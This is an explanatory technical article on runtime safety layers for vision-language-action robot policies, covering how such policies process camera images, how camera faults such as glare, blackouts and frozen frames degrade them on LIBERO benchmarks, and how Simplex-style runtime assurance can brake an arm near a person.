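# Monitoring and steering the visual representations of robot policies as a runtime safety measure

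## How a vision-language-action policy works and where a safety layer can attach

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots by hand. The resulting policy uses one set of weights for many tasks. Its camera input is a weak point because glare on the table or a bumped camera mount can produce images unlike anything in the training data, which can degrade the robot's behaviour.

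A runtime safety layer runs alongside the policy while the robot moves, without changing the policy's weights. Some safety layers sit outside the network and check its commands. Others read or change the policy's representations, the internal values (activations) that the network computes from each image. How much a safety layer inside the network can do depends on what those values contain at each stage and how much has already gone wrong by then.

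In this example, a robot arm is bolted to a table, with one camera overhead and another on its wrist. It has been told to put the blue cup on the tray. A person sits across the table and sometimes reaches over for another cup.

### One control step

Most VLA policies have a vision encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026). *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a clear example of this sequence, an open policy with 7 billion parameters.

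Software first shrinks the overhead image to 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder divides it into square patches and computes a vector for each one. OpenVLA's encoder uses two pretrained networks side by side. SigLIP was trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone and captures more spatial detail. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports 256 patch vectors per camera view, which makes a grid of 16 by 16. If the table is a metre wide and fills the frame, each patch covers about six centimetres, a bit less than the width of a mug.

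A small network called the projector converts the patch vectors into visual tokens, which the language backbone can accept. The backbone, a Llama 2 language model, receives them together with tokens for the words of the instruction. In each of its layers, the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention, which lets the model connect the words "blue cup" with the patches that show one. OpenVLA then produces its action the way a chatbot produces text, one token at a time. Three tokens give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation and one gives its opening. Each token stands for one of 256 steps on a scale. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again. Kim and colleagues report that a single action takes 0.33 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, which is slow for an arm near a moving hand.

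π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, replaces the action tokens with a second, smaller network. In the design that Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, set out, a backbone of about 2 billion parameters processes the images and text, and an action expert of 300 million parameters produces continuous movements by flow matching. During training, the developers mix a demonstrated movement a with random noise ω in the proportion τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω, and the expert learns to predict the difference between noise and movement from the mixture. During operation the expert starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement in ten small steps. Simple motor controllers then track the resulting targets at 50 commands a second. Black and colleagues add no trajectory planning or collision detection after the policy, so in their system nothing downstream would notice an arm heading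 for someone's wrist.

The newer π0.7 keeps this pattern at a larger size, with a 4-billion-parameter backbone that includes a 400-million-parameter vision encoder, and a separate action expert of 860 million parameters (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Its encoder now compresses several past frames into a fixed number of tokens. This matters for monitoring because a visual token may no longer correspond to one patch of one image, and a corrupted frame can keep affecting the tokens for as long as it stays in the history.

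### Action chunks

π0.5 generates 50 consecutive actions at a time, a second's worth of motion. Such a sequence is an action chunk. Chunks make movement smoother and spread the cost of running a large network over many commands, but every action in a chunk rests on the image that the policy received at the start. As *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) puts the problem, the later actions depend on increasingly outdated information.

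Robots therefore often execute only part of a chunk before the policy processes a new camera image. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, predicts 50 actions and executes 16 or 25, depending on the robot, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned OpenVLA predicts 8 actions in the LIBERO simulator and executes all 8. At 50 commands a second, 25 actions take half a second, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres. The network's computing time adds to that half second.

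Replanning more often can create new problems. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. Switching between them midway requires a sharp acceleration. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on moving objects, including objects on a real conveyor belt. The best number of actions to execute before replanning was 5 for one version of the policy and 15 for a version with more training. The version with more training barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so when it replanned early, it received almost the same image, predicted the same slow start and stalled. They also tried cutting a chunk short whenever several sampled chunks disagreed, but this never beat the best fixed length, because the samples can agree even when the object is about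 to move away. Their real-robot comparisons used 15 to 20 trials per setting, so small differences mean little, but the stalling has a clear mechanism.

Chunks also limit any monitor that reads the policy's internals, because new activations appear only when the policy runs. If the person reaches across the table just after a chunk begins, the activations from that run contain no trace of the hand, so no monitor reading them can detect it. A designer could run the vision encoder alone on every new frame, which takes a fraction of the compute of the whole policy, or use a separate sensor to cover the time between runs.

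### Where a layer can read or write

A safety layer can attach at six places along this chain. Later places offer more information about the intended motion, but by then more of the information about the scene has been lost or distorted.

| Place | What is present | What has already happened upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pixels | The whole picture at full resolution | Glare, blur or a hand over the lens has hidden part of the scene |
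| Encoder layers | Local texture early on, objects and their parts later, mostly still tied to a position | Shrinking the picture has removed fine detail |
| Visual tokens | In most policies, one vector per patch, so a fault still has a location | The encoder has turned the glare into features, perhaps those of a white cup |
| Language backbone | Scene, instruction and often joint positions together, including which cup is the target | Attention has spread the error from a few patches to other tokens |
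| Action expert | The chunk as it takes shape from noise | The expert gets the scene only through the backbone, errors included |
| Output action | Target positions, speeds and gripper commands | The picture is gone, and a reach for the wrong place looks like any other reach |

Reading information inside the network takes little computation with linear probes, small models that estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of activations. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on OpenVLA, π0.5 and two related policies. The probes recovered information about the robot's state and its next action, the state generally better than the action. Part of this is expected, because π0.5 receives its joint positions as an input and only has to carry them forward. The probes also work on the average over all tokens,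 which suits a global quantity such as the height of the gripper but is poorly suited to a local fault, because a patch of glare that covers two tokens out of several hundred hardly changes the average.

Choosing where to modify a representation is harder than choosing where to read one, and the two architectures differ here. In OpenVLA, the action depends only on the backbone's last layer, so a change at any earlier layer passes through all the later layers before it affects the action. In π0.5, each layer of the action expert attends to the matching layer of the backbone. If a safety layer repairs the representation at layer 12 of 18, the expert still receives the unrepaired versions from the earlier layers. Repairing the pixels or the visual tokens avoids this problem, but the repair has to happen before the network has related the image to the task.

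The expert also limits what a monitor can detect from the backbone. In π0.5, information flows only from the backbone to the expert. The expert starts from random noise, so the same picture can lead to different chunks, such as one that passes to the left of the person's hand and one that passes to the right. The backbone's activations are identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the backbone gives both chunks the same score.

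The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues describes the vision encoder as typically frozen, or only lightly adjusted, during robot training, but *OpenVLA* reports that adjusting it was crucial to good performance. A monitor built on the public version of SigLIP may therefore measure features that the policy no longer uses.

### Detecting, correcting and handing over

Suppose a low sun throws glare across the blue cup. A safety layer might detect that the visual representation is abnormal and raise an alarm, try to restore the representation to what it would have been without the glare, or override the policy and stop the arm. These functions have very different requirements, though people often describe them as a single safety function.

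Detection needs read access and a threshold. Correction also needs write access and some reference for what the clean representation would have been. Handing over control needs a fallback controller that is ready to act. The Simplex architecture is an established design of this kind, in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one. The fallback also has to work without the corrupted image. If it uses the same camera to detect the person, the glare may disable both the policy and its safeguard, a common-cause failure.

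Detecting a failure does not determine how to respond to it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat monitoring, recovery and human takeover as separate mechanisms, and give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be wrong for that cup, or the command may have come too late. A monitor could raise the same alarm in all three cases, but correcting the visual representation would not fix a bad grip or a late command.

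### Task failure, physical harm and the LIBERO benchmark

Whether a robot completes its task is separate from whether it hurts anyone. If glare hides the blue cup, the arm might hover above the table until its time runs out, failing the task but hurting nobody. Without glare, the policy might find the cup at once and deliver it to the tray, but the forearm might hit the person's wrist on the way and hurt them.

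In most of this field's reported results, the first episode would count as a failure and the second as a success. Those results come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark built to study robots that learn tasks one after another. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. VLA studies mostly use four sets of ten tasks, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. A simulated Franka arm carries them out. Success is a logical condition on the final scene, such as one object being on another. The simulation ends as soon as the condition holds, so it leaves out anything the arm would have done next, such as swinging back past the person.

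Scores on the standard LIBERO tasks are already close to 100%. Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average from 76.5% to 97.1% with a better fine-tuning recipe, and the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all score between 96.5% and 98.1%. A safety layer can barely improve these results, so researchers use altered versions such as LIBERO-Plus, where changes to the camera and the scene lower the scores.

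The success rate does not measure force, contact or speed. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and lists LIBERO as static, with no test of physical safety and no people nearby. *VLSA* (2025) notes that LIBERO's objects rarely collide with the arm, and introduces SafeLIBERO, a version with obstacles in the way. SafeLIBERO counts collisions separately, and a collision does not end the episode, so a policy can still succeed after one.

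*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured part of what the success rate omits. It replayed LIBERO and a kitchen benchmark, RoboCasa-365, unchanged, and checked each run against limits on contact force, the tilt of a carried object, the displacement of bystander objects and several other quantities. Over 18,000 episodes, 58% of the failures and 22% of the successes broke at least one limit. Failure and danger are therefore related, but 42% of the failures broke no limit.

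On LIBERO alone the overlap is much smaller, because failures are so rare. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of its episodes and broke a limit in 22.4%. Episodes that succeeded but broke a limit made up 21.4% of the total, so only about 1% both failed and broke one. A monitor that predicted every task failure perfectly would therefore have caught fewer than one in twenty of the unsafe episodes. If a layer's only published result is a better success rate or a good record of predicting failure, there is a serious gap in the evidence that it improves safety.

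The limits are stand-ins for harm, and some are strict. Pushing a neighbouring cup by six millimetres counts as a violation, as does a contact of more than 200 newtons with the furniture. The simulator also computes brief impacts imprecisely. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot on a small real arm, where 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, but the pilot checked only two kinds of limit. Their simulated scenes contain no people, so these figures don't count blows to a person's wrist. LIBERO-Safety, by Cui and colleagues, is closer to the cup table example because it puts simulated human hands in the arm's way, some holding objects and some moving.

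## Which changes in the camera image make these policies fail

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared six VLA architectures and found that all of them chose actions mainly from the visual scene. The instruction mattered only when the scene left the task ambiguous. A runtime safety layer therefore has to handle many kinds of visual change, which differ in how much usable information they leave in the image.

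Some changes make the scene look different but keep the information in the image. If someone knocks the overhead camera at the cup table, the blue cup appears in a new place and at a new angle, but it is still visible. Dimmer light, mild blur and sensor noise are also changes of this kind. Other changes remove information, such as a sleeve covering the lens or a loose cable turning the image black. An image can also be out of date. A stalled video driver may keep delivering the last good frame, which still shows the person's hand on their own side of the table. Finally, the image may be clear and current but show something unfamiliar, such as a patterned tablecloth or a tray on the other side of the robot.

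A change can fall into different groups depending on its strength. Weak glare changes the cup's colour, but strong glare saturates the sensor, so nothing of the cup can be recovered from the image.

### Success by type of change on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters the LIBERO tasks one factor at a time, producing 10,030 variants in seven groups. The camera group moves the fixed camera to as much as twice its normal distance, swings it around the scene, or turns it by 2 to 10 degrees, but leaves the wrist camera unchanged. *DIVA* (2026) gives the group sizes and describes the official protocol, in which a policy trains only on the unaltered tasks and attempts each variant once.

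The table gives success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with Kim and colleagues' improved fine-tuning recipe. The π0.5 column comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), and the other results come from Fei and colleagues. The last of their columns shows a version of OpenVLA-OFT that they trained further on altered scenes.

| Change | Variants | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on altered scenes |
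|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 0.8 | 56.4 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 3.5 | 31.9 | 77.5 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 23.0 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 8.1 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 94.9 |
| Background | 1,076 | 34.8 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 15.2 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 28.5 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 77.6 |
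| All variants | 10,030 | 15.6 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |

The OpenVLA figures, from October 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. π0.5 fails on about a quarter of the camera variants, while OpenVLA failed on nearly all of them. Newer methods do better. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 88.4% success on camera changes without training on altered scenes, and *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.1% over all variants.

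Small differences between these scores mean little. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 themselves, it scored 77.4% overall and 66.2% on camera changes, about eight or nine points below the scores in the column above. Totals also need checking, because the policy that *ΔWAM* introduces has a published total of 87.8%, but its seven group scores average about 83% when weighted by the number of variants.

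Camera changes are usually harder than lighting changes, but not for every policy. *RoboSeed* (2026) measured 65.7% on camera changes and 94.9% on lighting for a policy called ABot-M0. *Leap-VLA* (2026) did worse on lighting, with 53.5% against 77.2% on camera changes. Its developers attribute the lower lighting result to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. Someone building a safety layer therefore has to measure the weaknesses of the policy it will protect.

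Much of the improvement since OpenVLA comes from the wrist camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one scored 10.4% on camera changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes. Success fell to almost zero when both images were black. At the cup table, the overhead camera shows the person, while the wrist camera mostly shows the cup. A policy that finishes the task from the wrist view alone would count as robust on this benchmark, although it may no longer have any image of the person's arm.

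In the layout group, adding unfamiliar objects barely affected several policies, but moving the target object made them fail much more often. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorised where objects usually stand. The encoder may represent a moved cup correctly while the rest of the network still sends the gripper to the usual place. A monitor that checks only for abnormal visual features could easily miss this problem.

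### Training policies to tolerate a moved camera

Developers can remove some of these failures before a runtime layer has to handle them. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to improve a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO task sets together. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from altered starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

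Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, reset the simulator to moments from a demonstration and rendered each from both the normal camera and a displaced one, so the correct movement was the same in both images. π0.5 succeeded in 16.8% of the camera variants when trained only on the normal view, 79.8% with ordinary training on the image pairs, and 87.2% when training also penalized disagreement between the two views.

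The penalty acts on the action expert's output. For a given mixture of noise and movement, let u be the correct prediction, and let v₀ and v₁ be the expert's predictions from the two views. If m is their average and d is half their difference, the training loss for the pair is

‖m − u‖² + w‖d‖².

Ordinary training on both views has w = 1. The extra term raises w to about 2.8, so it adds no new target and only penalizes disagreement more heavily. As a control, Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to pairs from different moments, and success fell to 25.8%. The gain therefore depends on both images in a pair showing the same physical state.

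These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Huang and colleagues masked the wrist camera throughout. They also drew the training viewpoints from the same families of camera movement as the test viewpoints, although policies trained on only part of the range also improved outside it. On a real robot, the success rate from a camera position absent from training rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

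Huang and colleagues also tried to make the internal features from the two views agree, but this gave no reliable improvement. Two views can produce similar features at one layer and still lead to different actions. Any method that corrects representations could therefore bring the features closer to normal without making the robot move normally.

Training still leaves many failures for a runtime layer to catch. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 to predict each movement in every camera's coordinates as well as the robot's. On a real arm with a moved camera or a changed starting pose, this raised success from 28.3% to 58.3% over 60 trials.

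### Blur and covered lenses

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under ten visual faults, each at three strengths. Covering part of the image did the most damage. With 10%, 20% or 40% of the image masked, the policies kept an average of 32.7% of their normal success.

Mild blur alters the image, while stronger blur removes information from it. As the length of the smear grew from 5 to 15 pixels, π0.5's success rate fell from 67.0% of its normal level to 35.6% and then to 0.5%. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% of its normal level at all three strengths. It is odd that the mildest blur reduced TBD-VLA's success by a third and stronger blur reduced it no further, so something other than blur may have caused part of that loss. Chen and colleagues also ended every episode after 220 steps, so a policy could fail just by becoming slower.

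### Black and frozen cameras

A black image and a frozen image both deprive the policy of current information, but they make the robot move differently. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, using π0.5 and GR00T, a robot policy from Nvidia. They disabled either the fixed scene camera or the wrist camera, from the start of the episode or after the gripper had closed. They also trained each policy with and without proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position.

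Besides success, they recorded several signs of physical danger. The table shows how often each outcome occurred for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault present from the start, as a percentage of 150 simulated episodes per row. "Objects disturbed" means that a bystander object moved more than 2 centimetres. "Sustained force" means a contact above 100 newtons for at least five steps (a quarter of a second).

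| Camera fault | Success | Objects disturbed | Sustained force | Joint speed limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

Both faults make the task fail, but a frozen camera is much more dangerous. π0.5 tends to make smaller movements when the image is black, but when the image is frozen it keeps making movements of nearly normal size based on an outdated scene. GR00T also exceeded a joint speed limit far more often when its wrist camera froze (82.0% of episodes) than when it blacked out (3.3%).

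A blackout can also make the robot drop an object it is holding. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes, compared with 2.0% when the camera froze. The difference is about three episodes and could be chance. Without proprioception, however, the drop rate after a blackout rose to 28.7%, and for GR00T it reached 42.7%.

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the test with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. The policy succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the scene camera's image was black and five when it was frozen. It never succeeded when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. Unlike the simulated arm, the real one did not consistently approach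 its joint limits when the image froze, so the simulation may exaggerate that hazard.

Suh and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, training with black frames in 20% of the samples, also helped against frozen images, raising π0.5's success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0%. The second changes the representation without retraining, by replacing the faulty camera's visual tokens with their averages over normal training images. For a black scene camera, this raised task success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it can also make the robot more dangerous, since the share of episodes with disturbed objects doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the policy treats the average tokens as a valid view and resumes moving, although it still has no current information from that camera.

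### How a small error grows

A perceptual error can grow because each movement affects the next image. Let e be the gripper's distance from where it should be when the policy runs, and let b be the new error that a faulty image adds each time. A simple model of the next error is

e′ = a·e + b,

where a describes how the policy responds to being off course.

If a is below 1, the policy corrects part of the error on every run, and the error settles at b / (1 − a). With b at half a centimetre and a at 0.8, the gripper ends up 2.5 centimetres off, which might still be close enough to grasp a cup. If a is 1, the gripper drifts by another half centimetre on every run. If a is 1.1, the error reaches about 8 centimetres after ten runs and 29 after twenty, far enough to knock a neighbouring cup off the table.

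Real errors have many dimensions, and *a* changes as the arm moves, but the model shows why the same fault can be harmless in one situation and serious in another. A working wrist camera keeps *a* low because it shows the gap between the gripper and the cup directly. Training data can raise *a* because people who demonstrate a task rarely stray far from a good path, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. Once a fault has sent the arm off course, even a perfect camera delivers unfamiliar images, which is a further distribution shift.

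A frozen camera cuts this feedback entirely. If the last image shows the gripper to the right of the cup, the policy moves it left, receives the same image and moves it left again. Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera and compared the direction of the commands with those in a normal run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The median similarity was 0.99 to 1.00 during the first 20 steps, or one second, but between −0.10 and 0.07 from steps 50 to 79. Part of this drop occurs because the normal run has moved on to another phase of the task, but the robot's commands still no longer fit its situation.

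A safety layer therefore has about a second to respond to a frozen image before it does much damage, whereas a blackout can change the arm's movement immediately. Shorter delays can also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues executed every command five steps late, the seven policies kept only 15.7% to 44.5% of their normal success. They delayed the commands rather than the images, but in both cases the arm acts on an outdated view of the scene.

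### When the features of different tasks run together

An unfamiliar scene can also make the representation less informative. In *RARA*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a version of π0 trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. They ran its SigLIP encoder on images from five DROID tasks and five tasks in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. They averaged the 196 patch vectors for each of three cameras, then joined the three averages into a list of 3,456 numbers. They plotted these lists using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

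In the plot, the DROID tasks form separate groups, while the RoboCasa tasks fall into one compact region even though they involve different actions. Kang and colleagues call this feature collapse. It gives the part of the network that produces actions little information for telling situations apart.

Any other component that uses those features has the same problem. A probe trained to tell a full gripper from an empty one might give the same answer for every image in the new kitchen. A monitor that measures distance from the training data might correctly identify the kitchen as unfamiliar, but it would give similar scores to a safe reach and a dangerous one. Its alarm would then stay on constantly or, with a higher threshold, never come on.

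The evidence for collapse is a two-dimensional plot, with no measurement of how much information is lost. The plot can miss differences in the rest of the 3,456 dimensions, and averaging the patches discards most of the information about where things are. A designer can check whether the information is lost by training a new probe on labelled images from the new scene. If the new probe works, the representation still contains the information and only the old probe has failed.

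Kang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes features in a smaller policy without a language model. Ordinary fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations moved the visual features by about half their original magnitude, so an alarm threshold set before fine-tuning may no longer mean the same thing afterwards. Their method holds the features of related earlier recordings near their old values, which cut the movement to between 0.23 and 0.33 of that magnitude. Across 13 tasks, including some with GR00T, the method raised success in unfamiliar conditions by an average of 13.6 points.

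### What a layer could detect or correct

Correcting a policy's visual representations can work only while the image still contains the information the policy needs. Methods such as Feature Token Modulation, which adjusts the visual tokens, can use that information when the camera has moved, but no adjustment can recover a hand that the camera never captured. For that, the safety layer would need another camera, a different sensor or a memory of earlier frames, which is least reliable when someone is moving.

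A frozen frame looks normal on its own, but a program can often detect it without a neural network by checking timestamps or looking for exact repeats. Unfamiliar objects may instead cause false alarms, because the layer may detect them easily even when they are harmless.

| Change | Effect on the representation | Detection in principle | Correction in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | Objects remain recognisable, but their image positions no longer match the learned movements | Yes, by comparison with the normal view; small turns are harder | Yes, while the relevant objects stay in view |
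| Different lighting, mild blur or noise | Features shift across much of the image | Yes | Yes, until saturation or blur destroys the detail |
| Partly covered lens | Some tokens describe the obstruction, and later layers spread the error | Yes, often with a location | Only with information from another view, sensor or earlier frame |
| Black image | Tokens contain nothing about the scene | Yes, from the pixels alone | Only with information from elsewhere |
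| Frozen or delayed image | Features look normal but describe the past | Not from one frame; yes from timestamps, repeats or a mismatch with the arm's motion | Only by predicting the present or using another sensor |
| New objects or surroundings | Features may lie far from the training data or run together | Often, but harmless novelty also raises the score | Only if the encoder still separates the relevant situations |
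| Familiar objects in new places | Each object may look normal, while the arrangement is new | Difficult from individual patches; easier from the whole layout | Little to repair in the encoder if the error lies in the learned movement |

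## What established runtime assurance provides

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller that nobody has proved safe by adding a simpler, trusted mechanism that limits what the controller can make the machine do. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and robot arms, so it provides a standard for judging a safety layer that reads or changes a VLA policy's representations.

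*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as a function that takes the machine's current state and the main controller's proposed command, and returns the command that the machine carries out. The returned command must keep the machine within its safety limits and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the proposed command.

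The main controller can be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works. A developer can fine-tune a VLA policy or replace it with a larger one without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

Developers want a proof because some industries demand very high levels of safety. In commercial aviation, they must show that an aircraft meets strict safety constraints under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Testing a VLA policy could not establish so low a rate, since reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. But a proof is practical only for something much simpler than a network with billions of parameters.

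### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues devised the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an untrusted main controller, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. At the cup table, the main controller could be π0.5 and the fallback controller could brake every joint. The decision module would compare the arm's speed with its distance from the person's hand.

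The decision module has to switch while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain this with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can stay within those limits forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no braking can stop it in time. The safe set also depends on the controller in charge, and it is larger for an arm with stronger brakes.

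Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the safe set of a given fallback controller its recoverable region, R. It contains no unsafe state, and a system that starts in R under the fallback controller stays in R. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after command a. The decision module must switch whenever

f(s, a) is outside R.

The check therefore comes before the command takes effect. A designer can implement it by simulating one step, computing every state that one step could lead to, or shrinking R by the furthest the system can move in one step. For an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and receives 50 commands a second, R shrinks by one centimetre.

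For a robot whose fallback is to brake, the recoverable region follows from the stopping distance. A robot moving at speed v with a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). Phan and colleagues use this formula for a small ground rover. A real robot also keeps moving at full speed for a time t between the appearance of the danger and the first effect of the brakes, which adds v·t:

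stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the arm travels 10 centimetres before it starts to brake and about 6 more while braking, or about 16 centimetres in total. Most of that distance comes from the delay, so a faster alarm can help more than stronger brakes.

The gap between runs of the policy adds to the delay of a monitor that reads the policy's activations. With a gap of half a second, the total delay becomes 0.7 seconds and the stopping distance grows to 41 centimetres. Even a perfect monitor that raises its alarm on the first activations representing the hand could be too late.

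The decision module also needs to know the state. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can access the full state, and note that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past observations is prone to error. An arm's joint sensors measure the arm's position well, but a camera or another external sensor has to measure the position of the person's hand.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose placing a Simplex layer around controllers built on large neural networks. They point out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, rather than pixels or a network's internal features. They therefore want an explicit scene description between the network and the checks, with a stated uncertainty and the option of reporting "unknown". A representation-level layer that outputs only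 an anomaly score doesn't provide this, because the decision module can't compare a score of 0.8 with a distance of 16 centimetres.

### Unverified fallbacks and the return of control

Verifying a fallback controller is difficult for machines with nonlinear motion, which include most robot arms. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking each fallback plan while the machine operates. One control step goes as follows:

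1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner produces a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a safe condition, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if the motion is uncertain, computes all the states it could lead to.
4. If every state is acceptable, the decision module stores the sequence and sends its first command to the machine. If any state is unacceptable, or the check takes too long, the machine executes the next command from the sequence already in storage.

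The system starts with a stored safe sequence, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe sequence. This proves that a safe sequence is always available, whatever the main controller and the planner produce.

A decision module that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem, but the robot would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if each of its commands can be followed by a safe sequence of commands, the planner always finds such a sequence when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

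In a simulated test of the architecture, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but inside the architecture they kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

A VLA policy already produces part of what this design needs, since an action chunk followed by braking is a candidate sequence. The model used to check that sequence is harder to provide. The proof covers every disturbance included in the model, so at the cup table the model would have to include the person's movements. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s can reach any point within half a metre in one second, which covers much of the table. The decision module would therefore reject most sequences that executed a full chunk before braking, but it could accept sequences that executed a few actions and then stopped.

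In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback controller never hands control back, so a switch triggered by a few seconds of glare would be permanent. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex can return control to the main controller. It can do so after simulating the main controller for a number of steps and finding that none would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the state is well clear of the switching boundary. Returning control as soon as the alarm stops could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The choice of when to return control affects how well the robot works but not its safety, because the decision module still checks every command.

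Neural Simplex also retrains the neural controller while the fallback controller is in charge. Phan and colleagues compared two kinds of training on a simulated inverted pendulum. In one, the fallback controller's command replaced each dangerous command, and the neural controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the neural controller received a penalty for the dangerous command. When tested from 1,000 starting states, the controllers trained on replacements issued a dangerous command in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. A pendulum is far simpler than a robot arm, but developers who collect training data with a safety mechanism switched on should check whether the resulting policy is dangerous without it.

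Work on wheeled robots has brought Simplex closer to the conditions of a VLA policy. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a delivery robot's fallback controller keeps control for a minimum period, the dwell time, so that the robot's motion can settle before the main controller resumes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice between several fallback controllers and tests the system on a physical robot whose main controller learned by imitation, as most VLA policies do.

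The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period, so checking need not add much delay. However, it checked only the robot's distance from a planned path, which it could calculate from the robot's position and heading without recognising anything in an image.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it operates on F-16 fighters and predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The system then returns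 control to the pilot, according to the Air Force Test Center. Pilots can also override it.

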